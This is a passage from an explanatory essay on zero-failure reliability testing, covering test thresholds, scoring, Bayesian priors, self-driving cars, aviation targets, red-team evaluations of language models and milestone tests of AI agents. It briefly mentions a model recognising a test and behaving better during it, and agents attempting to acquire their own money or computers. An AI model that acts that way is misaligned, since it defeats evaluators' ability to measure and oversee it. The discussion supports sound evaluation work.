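| 60 | 42.5% (39.7–47.2%) | 55.7% (50.7–58.7%) |
| 200 | 38.3% (33.5–40.7%) | 41.2% (28.1–53.0%) |
| 600 | 34.5% (33.5–35.0%) | 30.3% (28.1–32.5%) |
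| 1,550 | 31.2% (25.1–34.9%) | 13.1% (5.4–20.8%) |

With 60 images, every version of OR-CNN did better than every version of CORAL-CNN. With 600 or 1,550 images, the ranking reversed. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest that OR-CNN makes more extreme errors, which are too rare to show up in a small set. A buyer who tested with only 60 faces would have chosen the algorithm that is worse under the stricter requirement.

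Each result depends on the one under-age face that looked oldest to the software, so a single wrong age can decide it. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (Yip, Bingham and colleagues, 2018) found conflicting birth dates for 1,779 of the 13,617 people in MORPH-II. Most of the differences were small, but the largest was 32 years. A gross error of this kind probably did not cause the reversal. An adult recorded as a teenager would probably have raised the thresholds of all three versions of CORAL-CNN, but two of them kept the same score when the set grew from 600 to 1,550 images.

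In another database, such an error did decide the result. About 30 people had estimated the age of each person in a set of photographs, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treated the average estimate as if it came from software. The set contained 215 people with recorded ages from 6 to 17. One was recorded as a six-year-old boy but had an average estimate of almost 43, clearly because someone had entered his age wrongly. This mistake alone would have raised the required threshold from 29 to 43, but it would have changed the average error over all 215 people by only about two months.

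A threshold chosen after the test can make the reliability estimate too optimistic, so Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, that developers state it in advance. This would require a rule for what happens if the software fails. For a single threshold, they are more cautious than necessary. The threshold ends up too low for 99% reliability only if none of 299 randomly drawn test faces belongs to the 1% of under-age customers with the highest age estimates, and the probability of this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%.

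This differs from choosing the best of 20 detectors, because a higher threshold flags everyone that a lower one flags. If any inadequate threshold passes, the highest inadequate one passes too, so trying all of them carries no more risk of passing an inadequate threshold than trying that one alone.

A pass is too optimistic when the developer adjusts more than one setting. Suppose half the faces and half the customers are male, and the developer sets a separate threshold for each sex. The chance that the software misses more than 1% of under-age customers then rises to about 20%.

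Setting the threshold after the test also guarantees that the software passes, however bad it is. Poor software gets a threshold so high that it stops nearly everyone. A pass is therefore of little use to a shop unless it comes with the share of adults the software lets through.

### What should count as a failure

The factory has to decide in advance whether it counts as a failure if the blade stops a tenth of a second late but the person is still a metre away. Ghafouri used fixed rules to sort her planted errors into four levels of potential harm, from a procedural lapse with no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death, although no clinician reviewed them. A tenfold overdose is in the top level and a tenfold underdose is in the one below.

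Counting only serious failures makes the test easier to pass but puts no limit on milder ones, while if every failure counts, a component that never does serious harm can be rejected for a trivial lapse. The factory can set separate limits, for example by requiring 99% reliability against serious failures and 95% against failures of any kind. A component meets both requirements at 95% confidence if it has no serious failures and at most eight failures in total on a single test of 299 entries.

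If no trial failed in any way, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% both for all failures together and for serious failures alone, so a clean result does not show that serious failures are rarer than mild ones. To demonstrate that serious failures happen at most once in a thousand entries, the factory needs 2,995 trials.

Whoever defines a pass must also decide whether a correct result is enough. Among 587 hospital runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, Ghafouri's rule-based program flagged nine in which the agent rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory value needed to justify that decision. An agent that skips this check will eventually be wrong, so a hospital would have good reason to count these runs as failures.

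If failure is vaguely defined, a grader can detect an error and still pass the run. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine of them, the grading model identified a value reported by the agent that contradicted the record, but still graded the run safe. Instructing the grader to count any such value as a failure would make this less likely.

### Which trials to exclude

Some trials have no valid result, for example because the power goes out or the stopwatch jams. Engineers often record such a trial as "no test" and run a replacement. This does no harm if the cause is unrelated to the detector and the same rule applies to passes and failures.

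Looking for reasons to exclude a trial only after a failure makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the supplier blames half of the detector's failures on, for example, unusual light or a person's odd movement, and the engineer replaces those trials. A detector that is exactly 99% reliable then passes 22% of the time instead of 5%, the same rate as with a grader that misses half of all failures. The factory therefore has to write down the permitted reasons before the test. Whoever applies them should not know whether the machine stopped, and the test report should list every excluded trial.

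Correcting a wrong label after an apparent failure is also safe if the correction is right, because a real failure remains a failure. But people who want the component to pass may be too ready to blame the label. The engineer can guard against this by having a reviewer check the disputed cases mixed with some that passed, without knowing which are which. The reviewer may also find cases that passed only because the label was wrong.

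Excluding difficult cases is riskier because it changes what the test measures. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues would discard blurred or cropped photographs unless the shop's cameras produce similar ones. They would keep faces with sunglasses or heavy make-up, since customers will wear them, but might put them in a separate, stricter test. They suggest using faces that people find too hard to judge only for higher levels of certification.

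A buyer needs to know which level a product has passed. If 2% of under-age customers are hard to judge and the software misses half of them, those misses alone add one percentage point to its failure rate. A test with no failures on easier faces would not reveal this.

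## What earlier evidence adds to a clean result

Suppose the detector has passed all 299 entries, nobody disputes the scoring, and the factory manager asks for the probability that it is at least 99% reliable. The 95% confidence level only limits how often detectors below 99% reliability pass, so it doesn't give that probability. A Bayesian assessor can calculate it, but needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the failure rate held before the test. Using Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each failure rate p by the probability of the test result at that rate, here (1 − p)²⁹⁹, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the assessor's distribution after the test.

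### Starting from a uniform prior

The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the posterior probability that the failure rate is at most 1% is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

The classical confidence after n clean entries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The Bayesian exponent is n + 1 because integrating (1 − p)ⁿ raises the power by one. The Bayesian assessor therefore needs 298 clean entries for 95% confidence, one fewer than the classical rule. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) finds the same difference of one in a calculation for self-driving cars covering hundreds of millions of miles.

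Despite this near-agreement, the classical 95% can be read as the probability that a detector meets the requirement only if one accepts the uniform prior. That prior gives a detector just a 1% chance of meeting the requirement before testing, yet it can still be too generous. The test quickly rules out very bad detectors, so after 299 clean entries the result depends mainly on how the prior compares failure rates just below 1% with those just above. The uniform prior treats a rate between 0 and 1% as equally likely as one between 1% and 2%, which is too generous if most of a supplier's detectors fall just short of the requirement.

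Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and near 100%. With it, 191 trials without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. Statisticians use both priors to express ignorance, yet the numbers of trials they require differ by over a hundred. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, warns that the required number of trials is very sensitive to the prior. She observes that someone who insists on a zero-failure test probably wants to rely on the test results alone, but that choosing a prior that adds no information is "far from trivial".

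### Predicting the next trials

The manager may care less about the failure rate than about whether the detector will miss anyone next month. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next m trials all pass after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 299 clean entries, the chance that the next 299 are also clean is 300/599, or about 50%. The assessor expects about one miss among those next 299. To be 95% sure that 299 entries in use will all be clean, the factory would need 5,680 clean entries in the test, 19 times as many as for the original requirement.

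Rahrouh sizes tests this way, so the number of trials depends on how many tasks the system must perform afterwards. That makes sense where a single failure would be catastrophic.

### Where the candidates come from

Neither prior above uses any information about the supplier. Suppose that 90% of the detectors submitted to the factory are 98.9% reliable and 10% are 99.99% reliable. Of 1,000 detectors, the test accepts about 130:

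| | 98.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of 299 clean entries | 3.66% | 97.05% |
| Accepted | 33 | 97 |

About a quarter of the accepted detectors, 33 out of 130, are less than 99% reliable. The test worked as designed, since it passed fewer than 5% of the inadequate detectors. But so many inadequate detectors were tested that the few percent that passed make up a large part of those accepted.

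If 10% of the submitted detectors were inadequate, about 0.4% of the accepted ones would be inadequate, but that share would rise to 79% if 99% of those submitted were inadequate. So the same clean result can leave the manager almost certain that a detector is good enough, or fairly sure that it isn't.

With the original mix, a second clean run of 299 fresh entries would reduce the share of inadequate detectors among those accepted from a quarter to about 1.3%. Reducing the share to 5% would take 470 clean entries per detector.

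### Stating only part of a prior

Few assessors could describe a supplier's output this precisely. An assessor might say, "I am 75% sure that the detector is at least 99.9% reliable," but have no basis for dividing the remaining 25% among lower reliabilities. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao used for correlated trials, requires only that statement. With independent trials, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

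For a clean result, the prior that agrees with the stated belief and gives the lowest posterior confidence has a simple form. It makes the good detectors as bad as the belief allows, which is exactly 99.9% reliable, because that lowers their chance of passing. It puts all the others just below 99%, where a detector that falls short has the best chance of passing. If θ is the assessor's probability that the detector is at least 99.9% reliable, the posterior confidence in 99% after n clean entries is at least

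θ × 0.999ⁿ / [θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ]

For 95% posterior confidence, the factory needs the following numbers of clean entries.

| Prior probability of at least 99.9% reliability | Clean entries needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |

The earlier evidence shortens the test only if the assessor is more than about 56% sure that the detector is at least 99.9% reliable. An assessor who is 95% sure is already confident enough, so the formula requires no test. A supplier can shorten the test by 121 entries, without improving the detector, by persuading the assessor to raise the prior from 75% to 90%.

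### The self-driving car study

Zhao and colleagues apply this method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, used classical statistics to calculate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than theirs. Zhao and colleagues assume that the developers aim to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure before road testing that the developers have succeeded needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

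The calculation treats each mile as an independent trial with a constant chance of a fatality, so it holds only if neither the car nor its surroundings change in ways that affect this chance. It also assumes that no car can have a fatality rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway however good the software is.

Even a strong prior stops helping when the claimed failure rate is close to the developers' target. With a 90% prior belief that the camera's failure rate is at most 0.1%, a claim of at most 0.12% needs about 3,700 clean entries, compared with 2,500 for the classical test. No amount of testing supports a claim below 0.1%, because the stated belief gives no reason to expect a lower rate than that.

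After one fatality, the 90% belief also loses its advantage. To claim at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, an assessor with that belief needs 3.88 billion miles, while one with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. The worst prior now gives good cars the lowest fatality rate the assumptions allow, one in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not have had a fatality yet, so the recorded fatality counts heavily against the belief that this is a good car.

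Zhao and colleagues also ask how much testing carries over to a new version of the car or to a new city. If the first version has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the second is no worse, the second needs no further testing. With 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more miles, and with 80% certainty about 170 million. The last figure is higher than for the first version, despite the extra data, because the 90% belief concerned the first version and supports the second only through the comparison. A developer who retrains a component therefore needs good grounds for believing that it is no worse before claiming credit for the old results.

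### Conservative about what?

The most pessimistic prior depends on the question, so an assessor has to find it again for each one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the lowest probability that the next m trials will all pass, given partial beliefs and past results. The prior that produces this lowest probability differs from the one that produces the most pessimistic bound on the failure rate.

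For the assessor who is 75% sure that the detector is at least 99.9% reliable and has seen 299 clean entries, the chance that the next 299 are also clean is 73% under the prior that was worst for the 99% claim. A different prior lowers that chance to 69%. It puts the remaining 25% of the probability at about 99.64% reliability, where a detector is good enough to pass the test reasonably often but bad enough to be likely to fail during the next 299 entries. An assessor who reused the first prior would be too optimistic while believing that the estimate was cautious.

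### Extending use gradually

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses predictions of this kind to decide how fast to introduce a new system. Developers often begin with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. The paper calculates how much more the system can operate, given its record so far, before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, and calls this amount the *confidence horizon*.

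The simplest version needs only one belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause a mishap. It assumes the worst case if the system does have such a fault. The confidence horizon, which is how much further operation can be expected to be mishap-free at the required confidence, is then a fixed multiple of the mishap-free operation so far. If the assessor is 92% sure that the system has no such fault and wants 95% confidence of no mishap, the multiple is five. After two mishap-free months with a fixed number of vehicles, the operator can continue for another ten months with the same number.

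How far ahead the assessor can predict, as a multiple of past operation, depends strongly on the initial belief that the system is free of faults. To be 95% confident that the system will complete as much operation again without failure, the assessor must start out 82% sure that it has no faults. The required initial belief rises to 93% for ten times as much operation and to practically 95% for a hundred times as much, where the clean record adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

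A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory delivers vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. When future operation can be up to five times past operation, the total can grow sixfold, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After one year, the operator therefore has a horizon of about 1.45 more years, compared with five for a fixed fleet. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot with five vehicles for 24 months, followed by ten new vehicles a month. When production starts, the horizon drops to about 10 months. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

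It may be defensible to believe that a simple safety monitor on a factory crane has no faults, but not that a learned detector has none. Bishop and colleagues therefore also consider the belief that the failure rate is below some very low value. In one example, a decision maker is 80% sure that a self-driving car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence of no accident during the pilot. Accident-free driving then justifies three times as much further driving, so one car in the first month justifies three in the second and nine in the third. The 13 vehicle-months completed by then justify another 39, which is 4.3 months for nine cars. Each stage carries an accident risk of up to 10%, but the risk over the whole pilot is at most about 20%, provided the initial 80% was justified.

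The approximation works only while the assumed failure rate adds almost nothing to the risk. For the camera, a belief in 99.9% reliability soon reaches this limit. A detector that is exactly 99.9% reliable has a 74% chance of handling the next 299 entries without a miss, so the method never gives the camera a higher chance than that, however long its clean record. The factory could still start with one machine and keep its existing barrier there, so that a miss is recorded but injures nobody. This would let it collect evidence at little risk and add machines as the evidence accumulates.

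Bishop and colleagues point out that a single early mishap destroys the confidence built up this way. They consider that reasonable, since an early accident would be very surprising in a car as safe as intended.

### Using robustness as evidence

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes one source of a prior for classifiers. Its model combines the operational profile with tests of *robustness*, meaning how well a classifier's answers hold up under small changes to its input. The paper presents the model partly as a way to supply the prior knowledge that the self-driving car method needs.

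The assessor first divides the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs within a cell should have the same correct answer. Operational data then show how often inputs fall into each cell. Next, the assessor draws random inputs within each cell and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. Finally, the assessor multiplies each cell's error rate by its share of use and adds up the results:

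failure probability = Σ (share of use × error rate in the cell)

This is the same weighted average used to calculate the camera's reliability from its day and night entries, but over far more conditions. Dong and colleagues used 62,500 cells in a demonstration with points on a square. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49%, because the errors clustered near the border between the two classes, where many of the points also lay.

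The same classifier had an error rate of 1.8% on ordinary test data. If that data followed the operational profile, 1.8% is itself an estimate of the failure probability, far above the model's 97.5% upper bound of 0.49%. Dong and colleagues instead take the lower figure as a sign that the classifier is robust. That figure may be lower partly because of how the model treats cells without data. It counts the classifier's own majority answer in such a cell as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there.

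An image classifier has too many possible inputs for anyone to examine every cell, so Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers. They estimate the operational profile from those numbers and test the classifier's robustness around a random sample of images. This makes the method usable for something like the camera, but it adds another approximation. The factory could use the result to help decide how much to trust a detector before the 299 entries. The result would be a poor substitute for those entries, because small changes to pictures of upright people don't show how the detector handles someone crouching.

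### Whether anyone can justify the prior

Regulators already combine evidence about design with evidence from testing, though not always numerically. According to Bishop and colleagues, the British nuclear regulator asks for proof of good development practice as well as independent checks that include statistical testing. Western civil aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur at most once in a billion flight hours. No feasible test could demonstrate such a low failure rate for software, so they accept evidence that the developers followed demanding procedures.

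Such evidence is much harder to turn into a probability for a learned component, whose parameters nobody can check against a specification. Even ordinary software can be unreliable after careful development. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier version of the self-driving car study, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) say it is "an unsolved problem" how to support enough confidence that such cars are as safe as people now want.

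Conservative Bayesian inference prevents the assessor from adding unsupported details to a belief, but the belief itself may still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a separate safety system that uses no machine learning and is simple enough to verify, or on how many similar systems proved safe after long use. They advise against extrapolating from a decline in how often human drivers take over, because drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger, and the latest software update may have reversed the trend without anyone noticing.

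These are good reasons to distrust a favourable prior, but a manager who treats 299 clean entries as a 95% probability of adequate reliability is also making an assumption about the supply of detectors. If the inadequate detectors are all just short of 99% reliable and the others are 99.9% reliable, the probability reaches 95% only when at least 56% of the submitted detectors belong to the better group. Prior evidence shortens the test above this same threshold, and the manager may have no more evidence that the supply meets it than the Bayesian has for a prior.

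It therefore seems sensible for the factory to be more willing to lengthen the test for a supplier it doubts than to shorten it for one it trusts. It can keep 299 entries as a minimum, since that number requires no agreement about priors. If its records suggest that most submitted detectors fall slightly short, it can ask for 470 or more. It should shorten the test only if someone independent of the supplier has checked the evidence for doing so.

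The factory can improve those records by tracking the detectors it accepts and noting every failure in use. It needs to record whether each failure was a missed person or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study classifiers whose records show that a failure occurred but not which kind. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such records cautiously can end up with a dangerously optimistic estimate.

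## Whether 99% is reliable enough

A detector that only just meets the 99% requirement misses one person in a hundred. Whether the factory can accept that depends on how often people walk into the work area and what happens to someone the camera misses. Someone has to choose the required reliability before the zero-failure test begins, so the test result can't be used to decide whether 99% is enough.

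### From one trial to a year of use

If 20 people enter the work area each working day, a 99% reliable detector misses one person every five working days on average. The chance of at least one miss in a five-day week, which has 100 entries, is 63%. In a year of 250 working days, the detector misses about 50 people. For a 95% chance of a whole year without a miss, it would have to be about 99.999% reliable, and demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes about 292,000 entries without a miss.

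A content filter that is 99% reliable and checks 10,000 messages a day makes about 100 mistakes a day. The operator may be satisfied with that if the mistakes are missed advertisements that moderators delete later, but 100 missed death threats a day is far too many.

These totals hold even if failures cluster, but the 63% assumes that failures are independent. If the camera's 50 misses all happen in the same few weeks, most weeks have none.

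Failures matter more when every step of a task has to succeed. A program that books a business trip in 50 steps, each 99% reliable, completes 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its bookings if the steps fail independently. To complete 99% of them, each step must be 99.98% reliable, which takes 14,904 trials without a failure to demonstrate. The developer can instead treat a whole booking as one trial and run 299 of them. This involves almost the same number of steps, 14,950, but the steps within a booking no longer have to be independent.

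Retrying also helps. If the program detects each failed step and retries it once, it completes 99.5% of bookings, provided the second attempt is independent of the first.

### What counts as one trial

The factory could require 99% reliability per frame, per entry, per hour or per day. The table shows what each requirement permits if the machine runs eight hours a day, again with four-second entries and 25 frames a second.

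| One trial | Failures permitted per year | Normal use needed for 299 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A frame showing a person | 5,000 missed frames | 3 entries |
| An entry | 50 missed entries | 15 working days |
| An hour | 20 hours with a miss | 37 working days |
| A day | 2 or 3 days with a miss | 299 working days |

The frame requirement is the hardest to relate to safety. Suppose the camera has to detect a person within the first second (25 frames). If the 5,000 missed frames are isolated, the camera still detects everyone in time. If they come in runs of 25 at the start of an entry, it misses 200 people a year, four times as many as the entry requirement allows.

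With an average of 2.5 entries an hour, 99% reliability per hour corresponds to about 99.6% per entry if misses are independent. The hourly figure also falls when more people enter the work area, even if the detector has not changed. An hour in which the camera misses three people counts as only one failure.

### From the system's target to the component's

Safety engineers usually start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the component. Suppose that one in 50 people the camera misses would reach the blade before anyone else stopped the machine. With 5,000 entries a year, a 99% reliable camera then allows 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1 injury a year. If the factory tolerates at most one injury in a hundred years, the camera's permitted failure probability is

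p = 0.01 / (5,000 × 0.02) = 0.0001

The camera therefore needs to be 99.99% reliable, and demonstrating that takes 29,956 entries without a miss. The factory could instead move the blade further from the entrance. If only one missed person in 500 then reached it, 99.9% reliability would be enough.

Statistics cannot determine how much harm is tolerable, and the public may judge a machine more harshly than a person. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought even 320 would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them (quoted in Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*).

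Aviation has a formal procedure for such calculations. Engineers set a *quantitative safety objective*, an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, and divide it among the parts of the system. The procedure is established for hardware, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes a way to extend it to learned components. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign, using a neural network to detect the signs in images from a forward-facing camera.

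The pilots also watch for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour. A *fault tree*, which traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, shows how much of that limit each part may account for. After allowing for an average of two signs per flight, the limit for the sign detector is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations, or 99.98% reliability.

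Pai then derives a requirement for the neural network. The detector examines 12 successive pictures and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of pictures, independently each time, the detector overlooks about one sign in 20,000. That is well within the limit, so the network needs only 90% reliability per picture.

But successive pictures of the same sign look alike. If the network finds a sign either in all 12 pictures or in none, a 10% miss rate per picture means the detector overlooks 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. Verifying them requires testing on realistic sequences and checking the detector's own limit too. A zero-failure test of that limit at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 sequences.

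Pai also argues that the derived requirements are the tolerable worst case, because random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. This doesn't follow for the 90% figure on its own, as the example with 12 identical results shows. The proposal is still useful because it makes the engineer write down how a per-picture score is supposed to produce a safe system. It does not yet cover false alarms.

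### When a second safeguard helps

The factory could add a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. If the camera and the light curtain each miss 1% of entries and their failures are independent, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of entries. The factory then meets its injury target with a camera that is only 99% reliable.

Now suppose dust fills the work area during 10% of entries. Each safeguard misses 10% of the people who enter then and nobody else. Each still has a failure rate of 1%, but together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of entries, ten times as many as before. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same people, so the light curtain adds nothing.

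Testing the safeguards separately can't reveal this. Suppose each passes 299 entries of its own without a failure. If their failures are independent, the upper bound on the rate at which both fail together is about 1 in 40,000. Without that assumption, it is about 1 in 200, the same bound the factory would get from 598 clean entries with both safeguards running. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites Bishop and Povyakalo's general result that, when failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts of such a system separately gains nothing over testing the whole.

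The factory therefore needs a reason to expect its safeguards to fail independently, such as that they work on different physical principles. Two detectors trained on the same pictures are a poor choice because they will probably both miss a man crouching in dark overalls.

### Rare harm from language models

Developers of language models often use *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to draw harmful answers out of the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that it takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer to show, with 95% confidence, that a model gives harmful answers to less than 1% of such prompts. This is the same number of trials as for the camera. Seven of the eight test suites she examines have at least that many prompts.

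Rarer harm is harder to detect. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, there is a 73% chance that it will give none on StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts. Testing for that rate at 95% confidence takes 2,995 prompts. The longest of the eight suites has 2,100, and it consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur assumes these harm rates for illustration.

She measures the strength of a clean result by its *likelihood ratio*, which compares its probability under two hypotheses. If p_u is an unacceptable harm rate and p_s an acceptable one, the ratio after n clean prompts is

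[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Suppose an assessor thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. The probability of no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. That result would therefore reduce the assessor's probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result reduces it from 50% to 7%.

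A clean result is the strongest evidence of safety that a fixed set of prompts can give, so the test can prove no more than a clean result's power to shift the odds between two failure rates allows. Kaur calls this limit the *evidential ceiling*. Summarising or relabelling the same results cannot raise it. If a test is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of any harm rate below about 1 in 72,000 against a rate half as high. The limit also applies to the camera's test, which a 99% reliable detector passes 5% of the time and a 99.5% reliable one passes 22% of the time, so a clean result shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 4.5.

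Kaur bases the strength of evidence needed on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one, this requires 915 prompts without a failure for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Severe harms need longer tests because people tolerate them less often and also want stronger evidence that they are rare. The tolerated rate has the larger effect, since dividing it by ten multiplies the number of prompts by about ten, whereas going from a ratio of 1/10 to 1/100 only doubles it.

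Kaur also compares a clean result on 520 prompts with a single harmful answer. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. A single harmful answer also favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with the lower rate would give between two and three harmful answers in the test and one with the higher rate would give about five.

Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds as much, if unsafe models have a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. If the expert instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages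 are illustrative, and developers would have to measure the expert's success rate against unsafe models by testing on a model known to be unsafe. A model that recognises the test and behaves better during it would make the result look stronger than it is.

When each prompt in a testing campaign depends on the previous answers, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Published results don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

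### Dangerous tasks with several steps

Developers also test whether an *AI agent*, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could complete a dangerous task such as acquiring its own money or computers. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so they divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. The result is clean if the agent never reaches the next milestone.

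In a test published in 2024, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use these results to calculate how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. That number depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

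Forty failures in 40 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, since 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could begin, so the risk is at most

(B − 3) × 0.00006

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more precise computer calculation raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record covers only 10 attempts.

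The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the testers need about 1,200 clean runs if every failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. A developer therefore has to find out whether the agent can save its progress before judging how much risk a clean record rules out.

Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this. The agent might learn from its failures or find a route that avoids a milestone. Several successes might also share a cause, as the failures did in the dusty work area. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a working password, passes every milestone with it, and fails them all without it. Its success rate at each of two milestones is 10%, but its chance of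 passing both at the first try is also 10%, compared with 1% if the successes were independent.

### Why testing becomes infeasible

Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails no more than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a billion, it takes about three billion, which would last 5,700 years at one trial a minute.

The civil aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a billion hours is roughly 115,000 years, so even a thousand copies of the system would have to run for more than a century. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit would take three times as long.

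Testing on recorded images is faster. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second would finish three billion in 35 days. But the factory would have to collect three billion independent images from real use and label them almost perfectly. With one wrong label per billion, a perfect detector would fail the test 95% of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it very demanding to demonstrate even a failure rate of one in a thousand by testing alone, because the test cases must match real use and the scoring must be correct. On their rough scale, a failure rate of one in a thousand calls for weak assurance, one in a million for modest assurance and one in a billion for strong assurance. A 99% requirement allows one failure in a hundred, which is ten times the rate for weak assurance.

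### Sampling where failures are likely

If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of cases, a tester can use *importance sampling*, which means testing those cases more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 1% of the people who enter the work area are crouching, and the camera hardly ever misses anyone else. The engineer tests 500 crouching and 500 upright people, and the camera misses five of the crouching people. The failure rate for crouching people is therefore about 1%, which adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% to the overall rate. An ordinary sample of 1,000 entries would have a 90% chance of containing no failures at all.

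In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models that solve school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability. They turned nine word problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The errors clustered in certain versions. In a problem about juggling coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred in versions with the fraction 2/7.

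The testers don't need to know in advance where the errors are. Their program starts with random versions of a problem and notes which ones the model gets wrong. It then makes the names and numbers from those versions more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate by weighting each case by

probability in the original distribution / probability in the new distribution

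This corrects for deliberately choosing difficult cases. The program also keeps drawing some cases from the original distribution, so that it leaves nothing out entirely.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer test cases than random sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered each problem 16 times and the majority answer counted. Each majority vote counts as one test case, although it requires many answers from the model. With four answers per problem, the reduction on the same template almost disappeared. Most of the other reductions were less than tenfold.

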